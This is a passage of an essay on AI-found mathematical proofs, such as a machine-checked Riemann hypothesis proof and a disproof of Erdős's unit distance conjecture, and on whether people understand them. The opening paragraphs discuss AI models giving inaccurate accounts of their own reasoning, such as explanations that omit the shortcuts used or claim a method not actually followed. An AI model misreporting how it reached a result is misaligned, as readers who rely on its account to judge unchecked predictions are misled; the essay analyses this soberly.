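This accident shows that a written account can look better while becoming a worse guide to what the model did. It is a single case, so it does not show how often other models leave things out. Even the original 11.2 percent would be too high for anyone who needed a complete account.

A model may also be unable to describe everything that affects its output. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. They discuss earlier research which found that only part of a model's internal activity can influence what it reports in words. They also argue mathematically that a model's internal states could have more properties than people could ever describe, because there are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. The argument does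 not establish whether trained models use any of the indescribable properties, which the researchers say is a question for experiment.

A model's false account of how it found a proof does not weaken the proof if a kernel has checked it, because readers never relied on that account. A model might write that it generalised a known lemma when it had tried thousands of variations until one worked, and the proof would still be correct. Similarly, a false explanation would not cast doubt on a molecule predicted to kill a bacterium if it has already done so in the laboratory.

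When a prediction hasn't been checked, its explanation may be part of the reader's reason for believing it. Suppose a model uses shortcuts for half of its predictions, and these are right half the time, while the others are right 95 percent of the time. A careful reader throws out every prediction whose explanation mentions a shortcut. If the explanations omit 11.2 percent of the shortcuts, about 9.5 percent of the remaining predictions are wrong. If they omit 36.4 percent, 17 percent of the remaining predictions are wrong, even though the explanations look equally sound to the reader in both cases.

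Readers can still use an unreliable account if it contains claims they can check. An agent might write that it chose a group of genes because they lie next to known defences against viruses. Biologists can check the DNA to see whether they do. If so, the genes' location is some evidence of what they are for, even if it had nothing to do with why the agent chose them.

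## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

A biologist who has watched a molecule kill a bacterium knows that it does, even if the model that suggested the molecule gave a false explanation. The biologist may still have no idea why it works. Mathematicians were in a similar position with the Riemann hypothesis in late November 2026. Several proof-checking kernels had accepted a proof of it, but nobody had published a full explanation that people could follow.

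### What people can do with a verdict

The number 2¹⁵ − 1 is 32,767. One person divides it by 7 and gets exactly 4,681. Another notices that 2¹⁵ is 8⁵ and remembers that x⁵ − 1 is always a multiple of x − 1, so 2¹⁵ − 1 must be a multiple of 7. Both know that the number isn't prime, but the second person can also see that 2²¹ − 1 is a multiple of 7, because 2²¹ is 8⁷, while the first has to divide again.

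Alison Hills, the philosopher whom Beisbart follows, describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. A person who understands can, at least to some degree:

- follow somebody else's explanation;
- explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reasons for it;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different.

Someone who knows only that kernels accepted Alpöge's proof cannot explain why the result is true. The kernels also checked the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, so this person knows that it holds too, but not why. Alpöge expects to extend the method to a wider family of functions, and they cannot judge whether he is right.

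A summary of a proof would not help readers much in understanding why the result is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, summarises the argument in three steps. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over primes, analysis turns the bound into a region where the zeta function has no zeros, and a symmetry of the function completes the argument. A reader could memorise these steps and repeat them correctly without knowing how to obtain the bound, which is the hard part.

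A verdict is still useful as a premise to people who don't understand the proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than (√x log x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. Nobody has counted the primes up to 10⁴⁰, but anyone who accepts the kernels' verdict on Alpöge's proof can drop Schoenfeld's "if" and use a calculator to conclude that the estimate, about 1.1 × 10³⁸, is wrong by less than 3.7 × 10²⁰, or about three parts in a billion billion.

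Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that once the Lean organisations had certified the proof, mathematicians could publicly justify accepting the theorem, but that explaining why the argument works and where its ideas might lead "was a further mathematical undertaking". They also distinguish understanding a result from making sense of it, which means fitting it into the rest of mathematics and sometimes changing the rest to fit. Geometers had to do this after the discovery of hyperbolic geometry.

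### Proofs that explain

Some proofs give people more understanding than others. Suppose somebody notices that 2⁹ − 1, 2¹² − 1 and 2¹⁵ − 1 are all multiples of 7. Dividing each number by 7 proves this, but the pattern still looks like a coincidence. It isn't one, because 9, 12 and 15 are all multiples of 3, which makes each number one less than a power of 8, and every power of 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

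Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the thing it is about, so that changing the property while keeping the idea of the proof gives a new theorem. If the exponent is 35 instead of 15, for example, the same idea shows that 2³⁵ − 1 is a multiple of both 31 and 127. Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument. His critics reply that one mechanical procedure for settling many questions would unify them well, though mathematicians find the proofs it produces unilluminating. Marc Lange asks whether the proof traces a striking feature of the result, such as the shared factor of 7, to a similar feature of the set-up.

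Steiner's, Kitcher's and Lange's accounts of explanation all concern the argument, not its readers. A proof of 17 million lines could contain an idea that satisfies all three accounts, but nobody would understand the theorem any better until somebody found that idea.

### Rav's oracle and Thurston's warning

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999. In it, an oracle can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be the end of mathematics. Mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while searching for proofs, and the oracle would leave them no reason to search.

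The Fields medallist William Thurston made a related argument in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that few people in the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof doubted the four-colour theorem, but that they felt "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't want a list.

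Thurston also offered his own early career as a warning. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that few people outside the field could follow. His theorems were correct and important, but within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another to stay away, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about them.

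Rav's oracle is a poor model of current AI systems in one respect, because it gives only a verdict. Alpöge's file contains a proof that other mathematicians can search for methods. Rav also assumed that a theorem-proving program could not have new ideas, an assumption that now looks out of date. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude's suggestions then left him in awe tens of times. The danger now is that files will contain new methods that nobody extracts.

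Thurston's view can also be taken too far. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, mostly shares it but says that knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous", even if the proof illuminates nothing. If an AI system used a huge case-by-case proof to settle a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but not satisfied, and would consider the work unfinished.

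### The social account of proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made a stronger claim in 1979, that an unread proof does not even give people good reason to believe its theorem. They argued that a theorem becomes credible when mathematicians read, criticise and reuse its proof, and that nobody does this with long mechanical proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton restated the case after OpenAI's release of October 2026. They regard a proof as a message from one person to others, and they say a Lean check transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. In their view, an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as a proof at all", and its usefulness is effectively zero if a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking from it. They compare knowing that a machine has solved a problem to knowing the trillionth digit of π.

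The first premise describes how mathematicians have usually come to trust theorems. It does not show that this is the only way, and the usual way is fallible, since Kempe's mistaken proof stood for eleven years. Kallel and El Louadi defend the 1979 paper by reading it as a claim that trustworthiness comes from readers, so an object that nobody can read has none. But people have read the kernels and the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the case for believing the theorem depends on them.

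The second premise is a prediction about what mathematicians will do, and Alpöge's proof is at least a partial exception. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that about a hundred volunteers were soon working on the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of it and that the rest builds the tools the argument needs. They relied so heavily on software that "reading" may be too strong a word for what they did, but they criticised the proof and tried to simplify it. The premise is more plausible for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, since few of their problems are famous enough to attract a hundred volunteers.

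The argument therefore fails to show that people should withhold belief. DeMillo and Lipton have a better case on the separate question of whether mathematics gains anything from a theorem whose proof nobody has read, but "effectively zero" is too low an estimate of the gain. Very little depends on the trillionth digit of π, but mathematicians have proved a great many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton answer that nobody goes through the literature systematically deleting such assumptions. That may be so, but anyone who wants to know about the primes up to 10⁴⁰ can use Schoenfeld's theorem without the assumption.

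DeMillo and Lipton also challenge any AI company that has solved an important problem to send somebody to an American Mathematical Society meeting to present the solution and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts nearly all reasonable proposals for short talks. This would be a good test of whether anyone at the company understands the result, but not of whether the result is true. An audience can't check a long proof during a talk, and Kempe would probably have passed with his flawed proof of the four-color theorem.

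### Whether a valuable proof must be correct

Weatherall and Wolfson call a proof correct if somebody could turn it into a formal proof, and say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic value.

Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something trivial, or something about objects unconnected to the rest of mathematics. They also hold that a proof nobody can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are trying to do, even when the theorem is interesting. That claim is hard to reconcile with their concession that people may value merely knowing that a theorem is true, because they can use it to prove others.

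They argue that correctness isn't necessary by pointing to fruitful mistakes. Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology with an 1895 paper and several supplements, which contained many errors. For example, he claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same homology as one (roughly, the same number of holes of each kind). He later found a counterexample, and the corrected question became the Poincaré conjecture. Three mathematicians received Fields Medals for work on that conjecture and related ones, and a fourth declined his.

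Kempe's case is an even closer example, because his mistake was in a proof. Appel and Haken's computer still used his colour swaps to test configurations.

Weatherall and Wolfson admit that an incorrect proof cannot justify belief by itself. Their examples show that failed attempts at proof can be more valuable to mathematics than many successful ones, but someone deciding whether to believe a theorem still needs a correct proof or evidence that one exists.

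They also say that the marks on a page, without the activity that produced them, don't show that anyone could formalise the proof. This is reasonable for a journal proof, where readers depend on the author's competence to fill the gaps, but it isn't true of a Lean file, which is already formal.

### Tao's rule

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts with the goal of solving as many mathematical problems as possible and expands it into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the past, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others, so mathematicians could reward people for finding proofs and expect the rest to follow. AI has sped up the first two stages most, and Tao expects a backlog of proofs at the later ones.

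Tao suggests as a rule of thumb that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would call a proof "incomplete" if nobody can explain it properly, even when a proof assistant's kernel has accepted it.

Whether Alpöge's formal proof is "incomplete" depends on its purpose. It has no missing steps, and it would be misleading to tell a newspaper reader that the Riemann hypothesis is still partly unproved. But if the task was to give mathematicians something they can teach and use, the work is unfinished. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes Poincaré's remark that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that the route "is not blocked by any obstacles", which is what a kernel can establish.

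Tao's rule does not require anyone to have every step of a proof in their head. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups without expecting any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. An expert can still explain its strategy in a lecture. Appel and Haken could do the same for their four-colour proof, so the rule requires something like the global surveyability that Secco and Pereira found in that proof.

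The rule does not exclude work done with AI either. Gamburd recounts a half-hour telephone call in which Tristan Buckmaster explained to Tao the main ideas of his AI-assisted work with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow.

The ban on publishing is more debatable. It makes sense for journals, whose referees have limited time. If it also covered posting a file online, Alpöge would have had to wait until he had mastered his own proof, and nobody else could have started checking or shortening it in the meantime.

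### A counterexample that people absorbed

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid has many such pairs if the unit is a length that occurs in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a grid point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance √65. If √65 is the unit, a large grid has nearly 8n pairs. Larger grids allow lengths that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε greater than 0, the number of pairs is less than n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

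On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. According to Kallel and El Louadi, mathematicians posted a version for human readers the same day. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026), describes this version as "human-digested" and somewhat simpler and more general than the original.

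The counterexample starts from the grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. It replaces these with richer number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. The numbers form a regular lattice in a high-dimensional space, and keeping only one coordinate of each puts them in the plane. With the right number systems, the number of points, n, is at most about Aᶠ and the number of pairs at unit distance is at least about Bᶠ, where B is larger than A. The number of such pairs is therefore at least about n raised to the power log B / log A. This power is greater than 1 and stays the same as f grows, which Erdős thought impossible.

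The model's argument needed several prime numbers to factorise in a special way in these number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine, read it and saw that one prime is enough. The group's example uses 101. The nine also traced the argument's main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory. By Hills's standard they clearly understood the result, since they could explain it, alter it and say which parts mattered.

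Their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Ignoring constant factors, n raised to that power reaches twice n only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, and the doubling then happens when n is about 2 × 10²¹. Senger had abandoned his attempt to lower the best known upper bound, n⁴ᐟ³, but published it within a week of the announcement because so many people had become interested. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cited a discussion thread and two public datasets on improving the exponent.

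The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, one hint is to look for a counterexample, which helps more than it might seem to because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another is to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin added that it would have helped to know that the number systems should grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, which would explain why the nine could digest the proof so quickly.

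They did not learn everything they had hoped to from understanding the counterexample. Thomas Bloom, also one of the nine, thinks it shows that number theory is more relevant to such problems than people suspected. But he adds that some colleagues may be disappointed, because it introduces no powerful new tools in geometry, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

### The Riemann hypothesis in late November

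No comparable account of Alpöge's proof existed eight days after its release. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had by then withdrawn his figure of 250,000 pages for a prose version, which had been a joke, and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

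He was right about the length. Volunteers had tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 percent and that the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the rewrite proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it the next day.

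Jay estimates that the rewrite corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this estimate uses the ratio of lines to pages from Alpöge's joke. The corrected ratio gives about 310 pages. Neither number is reliable, because Sernau's team tried to use as few lines as possible in the rewrite, so each line may contain more than a line of the original.

The closest thing to a readable account was a 265-page working draft that Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader who worked through the draft would learn how the argument fits together but would still depend on the Lean proof for the hardest parts.

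The comparison with the unit distance argument is too uneven to show that people will never absorb Alpöge's proof. The unit distance argument was short and used ideas that number theorists already knew, and people had improved its exposition before the nine mathematicians wrote their version. Mathematicians had also had six months to build on it by late November. Kallel and El Louadi, comparing it with OpenAI's August results, think the decisive factor is how many qualified people are willing to read a result. The Riemann hypothesis has plenty of such readers, so if mathematicians still haven't absorbed its proof after years, the reason will more likely be the proof itself.

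### Whether machines can write readable proofs

Since people have trouble explaining these proofs, they could ask machines to explain them. A readable proof only has to be right about the mathematics. It does not have to describe how a model found the argument, so it matters less here that models' accounts of themselves are unreliable.

Moradifam describes how two AI systems produced a formal Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 in early 2026, and how a mathematician, Sothanaphan, then translated it into an ordinary, readable argument. Moradifam suggests that mathematicians will increasingly come to understand results by interpreting finished proofs instead of constructing them.

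Models' own explanations are often poor. Tao finds their spelling and grammar nearly flawless, but says they dwell on trivial points and rush through the most original part of an argument. Idrissi likewise complains that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing.

More polish could even make a proof harder to understand. In a proof written by a person, an apology or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned to understand the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through his difficult papers. Tao worries that AI systems could remove this useful difficulty and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

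Developers train these systems in ways that do little to encourage clearer proofs. Gamburd notes that the most important reward in mathematics is the proof checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) calls the likely result "odorless" proofs, which are correct but lack the signs of strategy and motivation that experienced readers look for. It adds that those qualities are hard for a program to score. Training examples are also scarce, because mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts.

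Scarce examples and difficult scoring do not rule out such training. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people with limited time found the model's solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, people found them easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than when only correctness was rewarded. The experiment shows that what developers reward affects how readable a model's solutions are, although checking a school problem is much simpler than understanding a research proof.

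In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) proposes length as a target for research proofs. He would measure a proof's length after its author has used every applicable definition and lemma in a shared library and replaced repeated passages with new definitions. A program could calculate this length, and the measure fits Kitcher's idea that explanations derive many facts from few patterns.

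Sernau's rewrite suggests that shortening code is not enough to make it easy to read. The team cut the original by a factor of about 230, but it also released a separate edition, with extensive documentation, that it thought people would find easier to read. That edition has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the shortest version.

A better target might be what readers can do after reading an explanation. Developers could give the explanation to mathematicians, or to another model, and test for Hills's abilities by asking the reader to draw the conclusion in an altered case. They could also count how many of Gowers's hints the reader still needed. Both tests would be slow and expensive with human readers. With a model as the reader, training might produce explanations that suit only that model, so developers would need to keep some readers out of training, as they can with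 kernels.

Some theorems may have no readable proof. Logicians can show that no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem. With such a formula, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit, but no program can decide this for every statement. If a theorem's shortest proof ran to millions of pages, better training could improve the summary, but people would always have to rely on a checker for the proof itself. The Riemann hypothesis does not look like one of these theorems, since its proof became more than 200 times shorter within a week.
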